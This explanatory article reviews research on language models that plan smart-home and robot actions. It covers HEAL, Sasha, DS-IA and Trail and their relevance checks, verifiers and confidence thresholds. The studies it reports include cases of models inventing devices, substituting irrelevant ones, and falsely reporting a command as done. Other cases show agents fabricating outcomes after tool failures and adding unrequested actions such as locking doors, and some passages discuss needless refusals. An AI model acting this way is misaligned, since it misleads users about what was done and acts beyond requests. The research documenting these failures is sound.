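The third explanation comes from research on robots. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that turn an instruction and a list of objects in a room into goals for a robot. The researchers wrote 2,574 prompts in which the instruction didn't match the room, and ran them on 12 models in two simulated environments. In the most extreme mismatch, the room contained none of the objects the task needed.

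One such task was to load and start a washing machine in a room listed as containing a table, a cupboard and a plate. Two small reasoning models noted that the washing machine was not on the list but carried on. One wrote that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it".

In ordinary life, people seldom ask someone to load a washing machine they don't own, so it is sensible to treat the request as some evidence that the machine exists. A model goes wrong when it gives that evidence more weight than the device list. It could also have learned that lists tend to be incomplete, which is true in most text but much less true of a device list.

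Written reasoning is not a reliable record of why a model did something, so these examples only illustrate the explanation. An experiment with feedback is slightly better evidence. Llama 3 8B first wrote plans for rooms that had none of the objects needed. The researchers then told it either that its plan was inconsistent with the room or exactly which objects were missing. Its first plans included 66% of the missing objects the researchers checked for. That fell to 59% after the general warning and to 25% when the missing objects were named. A device list does not tell a model that its plan is inconsistent with the available devices or name the ones that are missing.

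Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with thinking on and off. In the household simulator, thinking made it better at ignoring an irrelevant object in the instruction and at recognising an object under a different name. But when every needed object was absent, its plans included 62% of the missing objects with thinking on, compared with 47% with thinking off. This evidence from one model suggests that thinking helps when a task is possible but makes the model more likely to invent objects when it is not.

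Many plans that invented nothing were still wrong. The researchers took the plans that mentioned no missing object and counted how many were refusals or empty plans, which they considered the only correct responses:

| Model | A needed object removed (%) | All needed objects absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 19 |
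| Mistral Large | 3 | 17 |

The first column is probably too harsh a measure, because a robot missing only the soap could reasonably load the clothes and report the problem. The results in the second column are harder to excuse, because the models found a use for whatever was in the room instead of refusing. With no washing machine available, one plan had the robot turn on the shower. In another, the model noted that there was no cat to pick up and told the robot to pick up some clothes. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when it told a loudspeaker to stop cleaning.

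### The same mistakes in a home

Suppose the model controls the lights-only home through a function called `set_level(room, percent)`. The user says "set the bedroom fan to 40%", but the home has no fan.

"Bedroom" and "40" fill both parameters, so structural alignment would lead the model to set the bedroom light to 40% even when the request is for a fan. The same function would fit requests about blinds, heating or the volume of a radio. The evidence for this prediction is causal, but it comes from small models and tools such as shop searches, and the SABEval experiments did not include home devices. A developer could test the prediction by adding a parameter that only a request about lights would fill, such as colour, and counting how often the model still sets the light when asked for a fan.

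A model that assumes the fan exists would instead write a command to `bedroom.fan`. Models do write such commands, and naming the missing objects makes them do it less, but nobody has shown that the inference in their written reasoning produces the command.

Training that rewards only finished answers could lead to either mistake, or to a third in which the model sends no command. It might just reply that the fan is now at 40%. Ordinary software would have nothing to reject, and the user would find out only by noticing that the air was not moving. *The Reasoning Trap* counted this kind of direct answer as a hallucination. Its experiments support a causal link between rewarding only finished answers and more hallucination, but the evidence on the roles of reasoning and of shifts in the model's representations is only correlational.

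## Asking whether any device is relevant before planning

A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it or adjust its internals, but it can change what it asks the model and in what order. The prompt in King and colleagues' prototype had the model both decide whether to decline and write the plan in a single reply. Their later system, Sasha, first asks the model only whether any device is relevant, then asks it to plan only if the answer is yes.

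### The five steps

Sasha starts from the same inputs as the earlier prototype, a command and a device list, and works through five steps.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying: is any device relevant? | The command, with either the full device list or only the devices' names | "success" or "failure" |
| Filtering: which devices are relevant? | The command and the device list | The entries for the relevant devices |
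| Planning: how can they meet the goal? | The command, the filtered devices and, for a lasting routine, the sensors | New settings or, for a routine, a trigger and an action |
| Execution | The plan | Calls to the devices' programming interfaces |
| Feedback: did the plan work? | The plan and the user's comment | A revised plan, or an apology |

Clarifying is the relevance check. In outline, the first four steps run like this:

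```
request = the user's command
names   = the names of all devices in the home

while model("Is any of these relevant?", request, names) == "failure":
    reply = ask_user("Nothing here seems relevant. Can you say more?")
    if reply is empty:
        stop                      # decline; no device changes
    request = request + reply     # check again with the added words

devices = model("Which devices are relevant?", request, device_list)
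plan    = model("How should these be set?", request, devices)
execute(plan)
```

King and colleagues do not describe a limit on how many times the loop can run. They use a language model for the check because a fixed table of goals and device types would rule out inventive plans, such as saving power with lights.

Filtering selects the smallest set of relevant devices, and the planner receives only that set. The planner then has fewer chances to include an unneeded device, such as a television, but it can't use a device that the filter missed.

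Users give feedback after Sasha has carried out a plan. If a user says "I'm bored" and Sasha turns on both the television and the speaker, the user can reply that one is enough, and the model revises the plan. This works well for a speaker but would be a poor safeguard for a front door, which would already be open when the user objected.

The later steps also do little to catch a request that the check wrongly lets through. Masood and colleagues rebuilt Sasha for a comparison and published their prompts. Their planning prompt tells the model that its job is to "figure out how to use" the appliances to carry out the instruction, which implies that there is a way to do it. Their version of the check is also stricter than a test of relevance, because it tests whether the devices can carry out the instruction. For example, an entry light is arguably relevant to "let the guest in", but it can't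 open the door.

### A tired user in a home with only lights

King and colleagues illustrate the loop with a user who says "I'm tired" in the lights-only home. They expect the check to return "failure", because nothing on the list has an obvious connection to tiredness. Sasha then tells the user that it found nothing relevant and asks for more information. The conversation can continue in two ways:

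- The user adds "I need help waking up". The model can connect waking up with the brightness and colour of the lights, so the check returns "success". The filter selects lights and the planner chooses their settings.
- The user adds "I could really use some coffee". The goal is now clear, but the home has no coffee maker. The check returns "failure" again, and no device changes.

Without the check, the request for coffee produces the entry-light plan described earlier, which the model justifies as providing "a bright, energizing atmosphere".

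The first "failure" in this example is debatable. Lights can help a tired person wake up or go to sleep, so "I'm tired" is ambiguous in this home. The request for coffee is unsupported. The check returns the same status for both, although more information would help only with the first. A better reply to the coffee request would name the missing device, but the status code alone doesn't identify it. Masood and colleagues' version of the check also returns an explanation, which could identify the device.

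A response counted as a "success" can also misread an ambiguous request. In the home with a coffee pot, King and colleagues expect Sasha to connect "I'm tired" with coffee and make some without asking, even though the user might want to go to bed.

### What the separate check changed

To measure each step's contribution, King and colleagues reran the 40 commands in the three simulated homes with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They tested the check both as a separate question and combined with filtering, in a single prompt that told the model to select the relevant devices or decline. Each version used either the full device list, including settings, or only the device names.

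The paper reports scores as changes from the original prototype. The absolute values below are the prototype's scores plus those changes, and rounding can shift them by 0.01.

| Version | GPT-4 FP | GPT-4 FN | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-3.5 FP | GPT-3.5 FN | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, one prompt | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Merged with filtering, full list | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
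| Merged with filtering, names only | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Separate check, full list | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Separate check, names only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

With a separate check on names, GPT-4's false positives fell from 19 of the 120 responses to one, while its false negatives rose from none to five. If about 42 of the requests were unsupported, as estimated earlier, GPT-4 acted on about 45% of them without the check and about 2% with it. With the check, it also declined about 6% of the requests that the homes could meet.

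The check made GPT-4 much better at telling supported requests from unsupported ones, not just more cautious. A system that declined at random would have to turn away about 95% of all requests to remove 18 of the 19 false positives, but GPT-4 lost only five supported requests.

GPT-3.5 improved less. Its false positives halved, but it still acted on about 45% of unsupported requests. With the check, it was about as likely to invent a plan as GPT-4 was without the check.

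How much a separate question helps, compared with the merged version, depends on the model. For GPT-3.5, the separate question accounted for nearly all of the improvement. For GPT-4, merging the check with filtering on the full list gave an accuracy of 0.94, against 0.95 for the best separate check, a difference of about one response in 120. The separate check produced fewer false positives, which has some value in a home with locks and ovens, but the merged version declined slightly fewer supported requests.

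The separate check was also fast. On the list of names, GPT-4 averaged 1.3 seconds and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.8 seconds, because the model only had to return a status. The merged step, which also did the filtering, took GPT-4 11.9 seconds on the full list and 4.8 seconds on the names.

With the full chain, GPT-4's average response time rose from the prototype's 9.5 seconds to 14.8, and the slowest response took 67 seconds. Filtering presumably added most of that time, but it raised GPT-4's relevance score by only 0.01 and GPT-3.5's by 0.02. The full chain had the same error rates as the check alone. In homes this small, a developer who only wanted to stop invented plans could keep the check and leave out the filter.

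King and colleagues tested Sasha on the same commands and homes in which they had found the problem, so its scores may overstate how well it works. They also didn't ask people to rate Sasha's plans, and they describe the benefit to user satisfaction as probable.

The strict scoring may also hide a loss of useful responses. In the lights-only home, it counts both "let the guest in" and "let me know when there's a visitor" as unsupported, although lights could help somewhat with either. Only one false positive remained in the whole test, so GPT-4 must have declined at least one of these requests, and the scoring would have counted that as an improvement.

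Later researchers found that the check can reduce performance on other models. When Lim and colleagues ran Sasha on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, it failed to activate a required device for 43% of direct commands, which they attribute to the checking and filtering steps. Yu and colleagues measured a 49% task success rate for Sasha with GPT-4o, although they attribute this mainly to its handling of a whole instruction at once. Both teams switched off the exchange with the user, so the user could not correct the check when it wrongly declined a request. Both also used only commands that their simulated homes could carry out, so their tests could not show whether the check prevents absurd plans. Masood and colleagues did include impossible requests, and a small model declined these far more often as part of Sasha than with a direct prompt.

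### Why a separate question might help

The prototype's prompt already told the model to decline if no devices were relevant, but the model often didn't decline. King and colleagues show that moving this decision into its own prompt helps, but they don't test why, so any explanation is partly conjecture.

In the prototype's reply format, the status came before the devices and the explanation, so the model had already written "success" when it chose the first setting. This counts against the idea that the model started writing a plan and then found a justification for it. If something pushed it towards a plan, it was probably the prompt. The opening lines said the model's job was to "assign settings to devices in response" to commands, and the prompt mentioned declining only at the end, as an exception.

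The merged version no longer required a plan but still told the model to pick out devices. This change removed most of GPT-4's false positives, while GPT-3.5 barely changed and improved only when the prompt stopped requesting devices altogether. These results fit the idea that models tend to pick devices when a prompt requests them, and that the weaker model is more susceptible to this. However, the prompts also differed in wording, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

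Training that rewards only finished answers may also contribute, because "no" fully answers a yes-or-no question but leaves a planning task unfinished. No experiment has tested this in a smart home.

Sasha's results are mixed evidence of a link to structural alignment bias. A list of names has no settings for a request's details to fit, so it should weaken the bias. The names-only list did reduce errors for both models when the check was separate, but when the check was merged with filtering, GPT-4's false positives doubled from 0.04 to 0.08 with that list.

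A cleaner experiment would keep the wording of the relevance question fixed and vary only whether the prompt also asks for a plan. If false positives rose when it did, combining the tasks would be the cause. If they didn't, Sasha's improvement would come more from the wording of the question, and a better single prompt might work as well.

### Seven people in a test home

King and colleagues also built a working version of Sasha in a large laboratory. The test home had lights, curtains, a coffee pot, a kettle, a fan, a music player, a television and a stand-in for a cleaning robot, which lit up when Sasha switched it on. Seven people spent 30 to 45 minutes each acting out daily routines such as coming home, getting up and holding a party, then scenarios of their own. They could phrase commands however they liked, and a researcher typed them in. The study covered only requests for immediate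 action.

Participants gave 198 commands and needed about three for each goal. They gave feedback an average of 0.27 times per command, often to adjust something to their taste or to mention a device that Sasha had missed. For example, when a participant said "I'm going to bed", Sasha left the kitchen light on until the participant pointed it out.

Sasha rejected 6% of the commands, or 11 when counted from the individual sessions. Three of these came from one person's morning routine. Sasha rejected commands more often when people invented their own scenarios (5 of 48) than in the set scenarios (6 of 150). This suggests that the check is less reliable when requests are less predictable, though the numbers are small.

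King and colleagues counted every rejection as a false negative, which is too harsh. For example, Sasha rejected "Is it raining outside?", but declining seems right because it had no internet access and no device in the home could answer.

The more important gap is that King and colleagues didn't count false positives, so the 6% measures how often Sasha turned people away but not how often it should have. The participants probably gave it few chances to produce false positives, since each session began with a tour of the devices. A new owner, or a child trying things out, would be more likely to ask for something impossible. King and colleagues say the risk of invented plans is higher in both cases.

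Sasha accepted at least one doubtful request. While acting out dinner, a participant told it to "clean up all the dishes". The home had no dishwasher, but Sasha rejected none of that participant's 12 commands in the scenario, so it must have produced some sort of plan, which the paper doesn't include.

### A relevant device that can't do the job

Another participant, acting out the end of a party, said "My friend threw up in the kitchen." Sasha turned the kitchen light up to full brightness and sent the cleaning robot to clean up. The participant admired the connection at first, then pointed out that such a robot can't clean up vomit and would only spread it. She said Sasha "needs to know what the limits of the devices are".

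The plan met the standard of the relevance check, because the request was about cleaning and the home had a cleaning robot. The scoring in the simulated homes would also have counted it as a success. But the plan was worse than no action, and its error is harder to spot than that of a plan in which a loudspeaker stops cleaning, because it sounds sensible.

The best-scoring version of the check receives only device names, so it has the least information about what the devices can do. It would probably pass "Dim the kitchen light" in a home where that light can only turn on and off, since a light is relevant to dimming. The 40 test commands were built around broad categories of goal, so they gave King and colleagues little evidence about how the check handles requests for functions a device lacks.

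A full device list would show that the kitchen light has no brightness setting. It wouldn't show that the robot vacuum can't clean up vomit, because manufacturers don't include that kind of limitation in a device's settings. The model would have to know this from general knowledge or find it in a description. Since Sasha relies so heavily on names, calling the robot `dry_floor_vacuum` might help, but nobody has tested whether that would stop the plan. Asking whether the device can complete the job, as Masood and colleagues' prompt does, might also lead the model to use what it already knows about robot vacuums.

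### Goals that devices can meet only in part

Devices can meet many requests only in part. One participant told Sasha that he had finished watching a match and was going to have coffee and dinner. Sasha turned off the television, started the coffee machine and turned on the kitchen and dining room lights. It could do nothing about dinner, but the participant was happy with the result.

The check looks for any relevant device, so it lets a whole request through even if only one part is possible. In a home with only lights, the same request would get the answer "success" because the lights are relevant to dinner, even though nothing there can make coffee. The planner would then have to deal with the impossible part, as the prototype did when it invented plans.

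Checking each part of a request separately would avoid this. Yu and colleagues' system, IoTGPT, breaks an instruction into subtasks and matches each one to a device. For "make the bedroom ready for sleep", the subtasks might be to adjust the air conditioner, set the humidifier and dim a light. When the system reuses a stored task and one of the devices is no longer available, it leaves out that device's subtask, tells the user and suggests alternatives. If the air conditioner were unavailable, the system would still set the humidifier and dim the light.

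IoTGPT completed up to 84% of tasks on its first attempt, but this doesn't show how well it handles missing devices, because each of the 97 tasks came with a set of correct device commands. Breaking up a goal can also produce actions that nobody requested. Between 8% and 22% of IoTGPT's first attempts included extra commands, depending on the model. Told to save energy when no one was home, it switched off appliances and locked the door. Yu and colleagues consider many of these additions potentially useful, and some users would find locking the door useful.

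Some parts of a goal are beyond any device but easy for a person. *Nova* (2026), a project at Virginia Tech, builds this into the plan by sorting tasks into three groups. For "get this space ready for a party", they might be:

- **User-only tasks:** clear the coffee table and arrange the couch.
- **Machine-only tasks:** adjust the thermostat and play music.
- **Interdependent tasks:** vacuum the floor, which the robot can do only after someone has picked things up from it.

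Nova uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to examine the room. It turns the goal into a structured plan in six stages, then works through it with the user in a spoken conversation. The model runs on a small computer in the home.

This lets Nova decline part of a request. For "get this space ready for a party", it can leave the couch to the user and handle the music itself, whereas a system like Sasha has to accept or reject the whole request. The third group also covers a case that a check on device names would miss, in which the vacuum is relevant and capable of cleaning the floor but can't do it yet.

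The approach depends on correctly assigning each task to a person or a machine. In a test with 500 goals in three spaces, Nova assigned tasks with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for a larger model from the same family and 0.97 for cloud-based models. If the system gives a person's task to a machine, it may invent a plan, such as sending a vacuum cleaner to arrange the couch, while the opposite error leaves the user with a chore the home could have done. Overall accuracy doesn't show which error is more common.

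A system could also hand tasks to the user instead of reporting failure. In the home with only lights, it could answer the request for coffee by telling the user to make some and offering to light the kitchen. That answer is more honest than the entry-light plan but not much more useful, since the user presumably already knew how to make coffee.

A reasonable test for partial help is whether the user would still want it after hearing that the rest won't happen. Someone with a guest at the door would probably still want the entry light on, but someone who wants coffee probably wouldn't. Someone whose floor is covered in toys would want the vacuum to stay where it is until they have cleared the floor.

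## Checking each action against the list of devices

Sasha leaves the relevance check to a language model, which can get it wrong. Part of the check needs no judgement, because ordinary software can look in the device list to see whether the kitchen has a dehumidifier and get the same answer every time. Jin and colleagues built a system called DS-IA around such lookups, though a language model still reads each request first.

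### Sorting the request, then checking the plan

In the sorting stage, a language model receives the request and the device list. Its prompt tells it to check three things for each operation: whether the room exists, whether the device is in that room, and whether the device supports the action. The model gives a verdict and a reason for each operation, and the system treats the whole request as one of three types:

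- **Valid:** the home has everything the request mentions.
- **Invalid:** the request is for something the home doesn't have. The system refuses at once.
- **Mixed:** some parts are possible and others are not.

For valid and mixed requests, the model then writes a plan, using a prompt that includes the reasons from the sorting stage. A program called the verifier checks every action in the plan on the same three points as the sorting prompt, but by looking them up in the list of devices.

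Each action *a* has a room *r*, a device *d*, a function *f* and parameters *p*, such as a brightness value. The device list at time *t* supplies the set of rooms *R*, the set *D*ₜ of devices paired with their rooms, and the set *C*ₜ(*d*) of functions that device *d* offers. The three conditions are

> V_R(*a*) = 1 if *r* ∈ *R*, otherwise 0
>
> V_D(*a*) = 1 if (*d*, *r*) ∈ *D*ₜ, otherwise 0
>
> V_C(*a*) = 1 if *f* ∈ *C*ₜ(*d*), otherwise 0

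and an action passes only if all three hold:

> Φ(*a*) = V_R(*a*) ∧ V_D(*a*) ∧ V_C(*a*)

The room condition is logically redundant, because a pair can be in *D*ₜ only if its room is in *R*. It is still useful for the error message, since the user learns more from "there is no store room" than from "there is no dehumidifier in the store room".

The lights-only home has an `overhead_light` in three rooms, and the one in the kitchen can't dim, so the software has to look up functions by room and device together. None of the conditions covers the parameters *p* either, so a command to set the balcony light to 150% would pass because the light exists and has a brightness function. *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by listing the permitted range or options for each setting and rejecting any command outside them. The simulator in *SMH-Bench* does the same and leaves the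 home unchanged after a rejected command.

### A request that is only partly possible

In Jin and colleagues' worked example, the user wants the bedroom reading lamp on, the kitchen dehumidifier at 50% and the front door locked. The home has the lamp and a smart lock, but the kitchen contains only an oven and a fridge. The sorting stage therefore labels the request mixed, and the model drafts three actions:

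| Action | Room exists | Device is in it | Device has the function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the bedroom lamp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Set the kitchen dehumidifier to 50% | Yes | No | Nothing to look up | Replaced by an error |
| Lock the front door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |

The error replaces the failed action, so the other two keep their order. The system carries out those two and tells the user that it found no dehumidifier in the kitchen.

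Running the valid part makes sense here because the three actions are independent, but some actions depend on each other. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a routine that closes a window and then switches on the air conditioner. If only the window command works, the home overheats. In a home with no air conditioner, DS-IA would still close the window.

SafeHome lets users mark each command in a routine as "must" or "best-effort". In a routine for leaving the house, locking the door might be a must and turning off the lights best-effort. If a must command fails, the system stops and undoes the earlier commands where it can, though some, such as watering the garden for 15 minutes, can't be undone. A verifier finds a missing device before any command runs, so it can hold back the whole request with nothing to undo. But a spoken request comes without these marks, so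 the planner would have to work out whether one action depends on another, and ask the user if that is unclear.

*When Tools Fail* (2026), a test of software agents, uses a stricter rule in one of its prompts, which says the agent should stop and report which step failed if no tool can complete a required step. HomeBench can't show which policy is better for homes, because its answer key for mixed requests always treats running the valid part as correct.

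### What the experiments found

Jin and colleagues tested DS-IA on 2,500 HomeBench instructions, of which 38.6% were invalid. They compared it with two alternatives, and all three systems used Qwen2.5 7B. One alternative was the plain model, given the device list and four worked examples. The other was SAGE, an earlier system in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools to search for devices. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the output matched the answer key exactly.

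| Request | Plain model | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, possible | 67.0 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| One action, impossible | 14.1 | 29.8 | 87.0 |
| Several actions, all possible | 37.6 | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| Several actions, all impossible | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Several actions, mixed | 0.5 | 1.8 | 24.5 |
| All requests | 30.0 | 1.8 (doubtful) | 58.6 |

SAGE's overall score is inconsistent with its other scores. By Masood and colleagues' count, about four in five requests in HomeBench's test data ask for a single action. With that proportion, SAGE's overall score would be near 30%, about the same as the plain model's.

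The gain on impossible requests is very large. On mixed requests, DS-IA still made at least one mistake three times out of four, but its F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 77%.

Scores drop by almost 17 points on the simplest feasible requests, such as turning on a lamp. Jin and colleagues call this a slight loss, but these are probably the commands people give most often. Based on the figures above, DS-IA gets more single-action requests right than the plain model only if at least 18% of those requests are impossible. Few owners are likely to ask for missing devices that often. Still, a household might reasonably accept several needless refusals to avoid one wrong command to an oven.

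The verifier probably didn't cause the drop. A correct action for a possible request names a real room, device and function, so it passes if the list is accurate. More likely causes are wrong refusals in the sorting stage, the reasons this stage adds to the planner's prompt, or other differences between the prompts. The paper doesn't report how many possible requests the system refused.

To measure what the sorting stage contributes, Jin and colleagues removed it and ran 1,000 tasks with and without it:

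| | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible single-action requests refused | 83.3% | 88.7% |
| Model calls | 1,000 | 1,819 |
| Tokens | 3.0 million | 5.8 million |

The paper credits the sorting stage with the jump from 14% to 87% in the main test, but this comparison suggests that most of the gain came from the rest of the system, which refused 83% without it. The sorting stage turned away only 181 of the 1,000 tasks. If the sample had the usual mix, that is less than half the number of impossible tasks.

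No experiment removed the verifier, so its contribution to the 83% is unknown. The planner's prompt also tells the model to write `error_input` for missing devices, and that instruction may account for part of the result. The comparison leaves out possible requests, so it can't show whether sorting caused the 17-point drop.

Jin and colleagues give no response times. They argue that the sorting stage takes little time because a model reads text much faster than it writes, and that refusing early saves the model from writing about 427,000 tokens. But a planning call used about 3,000 tokens, and a device command is a few words long, so the model must also have read most of those tokens rather than written them. Most requests now wait for two model replies instead of one. The lookups should take almost no time.

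A smaller experiment tested whether DS-IA asks the user too many questions. For example, if a bedroom has two lamps and one is already on, "turn on the lamp" needs no question. On SAGE's 50-task test set, with GPT-4o-mini, DS-IA completed 71% of the clear tasks without asking the user, compared with 43% for SAGE. Both handled 75% of the ambiguous tasks correctly.

### A loudspeaker passes every level

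Suppose the planner responds to "stop cleaning" in King and colleagues' middle home, which has a loudspeaker but no cleaning robot. It might write either of two commands:

| Action | Room exists | Device is in it | Device has the function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `livingroom.cleaning_robot.off()` | Yes | No | Nothing to look up | Error |
| `livingroom.speaker.off()` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |

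The verifier removes the hallucinated device but accepts the substituted one, and more lookups of the same kind wouldn't change that. `livingroom.speaker.off()` is the right response to "stop the music", and the verifier receives the same action and device list when the speaker is a substitute, so it has to return the same result. Any check that leaves out the user's goal has this limit.

The verifier would block a command to a bedroom air conditioner that doesn't exist, but it would allow a command that set the living-room thermostat instead. Masood and colleagues also note that software can restrict commands to what a device is able to do but can't ensure that they match what the user meant.

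The sorting stage does read the request, so it could in principle catch the loudspeaker. But its prompt tells it to check whether the "mentioned" room and device exist, and "stop cleaning" mentions neither. The 87% doesn't show that it would catch the loudspeaker, because HomeBench contains few open-ended goals like this one.

Wu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much more often a model's output is valid than correct. Their own model produced valid commands or replies for 96% to 98% of requests in two small tests, but in a larger test a second model rated it as understanding only 75% of instructions. Phi-4-mini, another small model, scored 77% to 97% on validity and 34% on understanding. The requests differed between the tests, so the gaps are only approximate.

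### When the list is wrong

The verifier can make mistakes when the list doesn't match the devices the owner has. If the owner installs a fan and the list doesn't include it, the verifier rejects a request that the fan could carry out, and rewording the request won't help. If the owner throws out a heater that stays on the list, the verifier accepts a command for a device that is no longer there.

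Entries can also be incomplete. Masood and colleagues wrote 200 requests for which the list omitted the necessary function or marked it as unknown, and counted a refusal as correct. Qwen3.5 4B got 12.5% of these right with an ordinary prompt. A lookup should do far better, since a function that isn't on the list can't pass the check. But some of the test lists kept outdated functions beside a separate field with the current ones, and software that read the wrong field would accept the outdated ones. Letting the verifier return "unknown" as well as yes or no would help, because the system could then refresh the list before telling a user that the fan can't swivel.

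Offline devices need their own status. *C*ₜ(*d*) covers the functions available at time *t*, so a system could treat an unplugged lamp as having none. The verifier would then correctly block the command, but the system would tell the user that the lamp can't turn on when it only needs plugging in. A device can also go offline between the check and the command. Ahsan and colleagues treat such failures as normal in a smart home, and point out that the hub may detect them late.

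If a device doesn't respond, the command may still have worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that software agents that retried after an unclear error often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the state before retrying prevented many of these repeats. If a garage door opens and closes with the same command, a second command would undo the first.

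### What to do with a rejected action

After a rejection, the system can stop, tell the user or let the planner try again. Many systems make retrying easy. Home Assistant's sample code allows up to ten rounds with the model per request, so a failed call can lead straight to another attempt. Google's agent toolkit has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026).

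Retrying is useful if the planner wrote `kitchen.lamp` and the list has `kitchen.light`, but it is risky when no device fits. The verifier blocks devices that don't exist and passes real ones with a matching function, so a planner that retries until something passes can replace a hallucinated device with a real but irrelevant one. If each retry had a 20% chance of producing a permitted but irrelevant action, the chance of getting one within three retries would be 49% (1 − 0.8³).

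SAGE made this kind of mistake in one of Jin and colleagues' examples. The user asked it to set the store-room dehumidifier to 0, but the store room had no dehumidifier. SAGE set the one in the study instead, and that command would pass all three levels.

Older research on household robots shows a similar trade-off. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) replaced each step of a model's plan with the most similar action their simulator allowed, and gave the model a more relevant example plan. The share of plans that could run rose from 18% to 79%, but human judges rated fewer plans correct.

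A limit on retries reduces the risk without removing it. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (2025) describes a system with such a limit, and it still uses up its minimum number of retries when no function applies. It seems better to let the reason for the rejection decide:

| Reason for the rejection | Response |
|---|---|
| Misspelled name or wrong format | Retry once with the same device |
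| Missing room, device or function | Don't retry; tell the user what is missing |
| Value out of range | Tell the user the permitted range |
| Device offline or entry incomplete | Refresh the list, and check the device's state before repeating a command |

If the planner switches to a different device, the system should run the relevance check again with the user's original words. Nobody has tested this policy in a smart home.

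The software should also write the message to the user, or at least supply the facts for it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the agent confidently made something up in 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool. DS-IA avoids some of this risk by building its message from the verifier's record of rejected devices.

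## Declining when confidence is low

The verifier in DS-IA can confirm that a loudspeaker exists and can be switched off, but not whether switching it off has anything to do with cleaning. A language model can estimate that and attach a probability to its estimate. Masood and colleagues built their system, Trail, around such probabilities. It declines a request when its best action is too unlikely to be right.

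### Three choices and one product

Trail runs on a decision model, a kind of language model that writes no text. It receives a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Trail uses JevK5, a decision model built on Qwen3.5 4B, which the researchers trained further on 100,000 smart-home decisions. Trail handles a request in six steps:

1. Split the request into single commands.
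2. Ask which room the command refers to. The options are the rooms on the device list, plus "none".
3. Take the most probable room and ask which of its devices the command controls, again with "none" as an option.
4. Take the most probable device and ask which operation the command needs, with "none" as an option.
5. Multiply the three probabilities. If the product is below the confidence threshold of 0.27, decline.
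6. Otherwise, work out any value the operation needs, such as a temperature, and decline if it is outside the permitted range.

Every device option comes from the device list, so Trail can't command a hallucinated device. It could still substitute a real device for the one requested, and the "none" option is there to prevent that. But Trail never selects "none", even when it has the highest probability. Trail instead continues with the most probable real device and keeps that device's low probability.

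Suppose a user asks for the bedroom air conditioner, and the bedroom has only a fan and a light. These figures are illustrative:

| Question | Best real option | Probability | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which room? | Bedroom | 0.95 | 0.05 in total |
| Which device? | Fan | 0.20 | "None" 0.75, light 0.05 |
| Which operation? | Turn on | 0.90 | 0.10 in total |

The product is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.17, so Trail declines. If Trail instead dropped "none" and renormalised the other options to add up to 1, the fan would have a probability of 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, the product would be 0.68, and the fan would start.

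Trail can also decline when a real option has the highest probability at every level, because it multiplies the probabilities together. Three probabilities of 0.6 give 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22, which is too low. If all three are equal, each must be at least 0.65 for Trail to accept the request.

Conversely, Trail can act despite a fairly clear "none". If the room and the operation are certain and the fan has a probability of 0.30, the product is 0.30 and the fan starts, even though "none" may have had a probability of 0.70. This can happen because Masood and colleagues wait for the full product before deciding, so that one uncertain level does not determine the outcome.

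The product estimates whether one particular action is right, not whether any device can serve the goal. In the lights-only home, "make it cozy" could apply to two lamps in the living room and one in the bedroom. If the probability is spread across them, the product may fall below 0.27. A low product can therefore mean that the request is either unsupported or ambiguous. The probability of "none" would help distinguish these cases, but Trail returns `error_input` for both.

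If the two lights were the only options and equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.5 and Trail would act. But Trail declined "turn off the light" in the researchers' example home, which has two lights, so the model presumably assigned a large share of the probability to "none".

### Whether the probabilities are accurate

A threshold is easier to interpret if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

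The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 80% of them right, and 40 answers at 0.6 confidence and gets 70% right. Both gaps are 0.1, so the error is 0.1, even though the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

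Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often worked best. A model first produces a raw score *z* for each option, then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number *T* before the conversion:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With two options that score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at *T* = 1, 0.73 at *T* = 2 and 0.98 at *T* = 0.5. Developers choose the *T* that best fits examples the model did not train on. Changing *T* doesn't change which option is most likely, but it can change whether Trail declines. For example, the product of the probabilities over three levels is 0.68 if each is 0.88, but 0.39 if each is 0.73.

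Masood and colleagues fitted *T* on half of about 7,000 such decisions and got 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is only mildly reassuring, because a single *T* covers questions about rooms, devices, operations and settings, and the model could be overconfident about some and underconfident about others. The paper does not report a calibration error.

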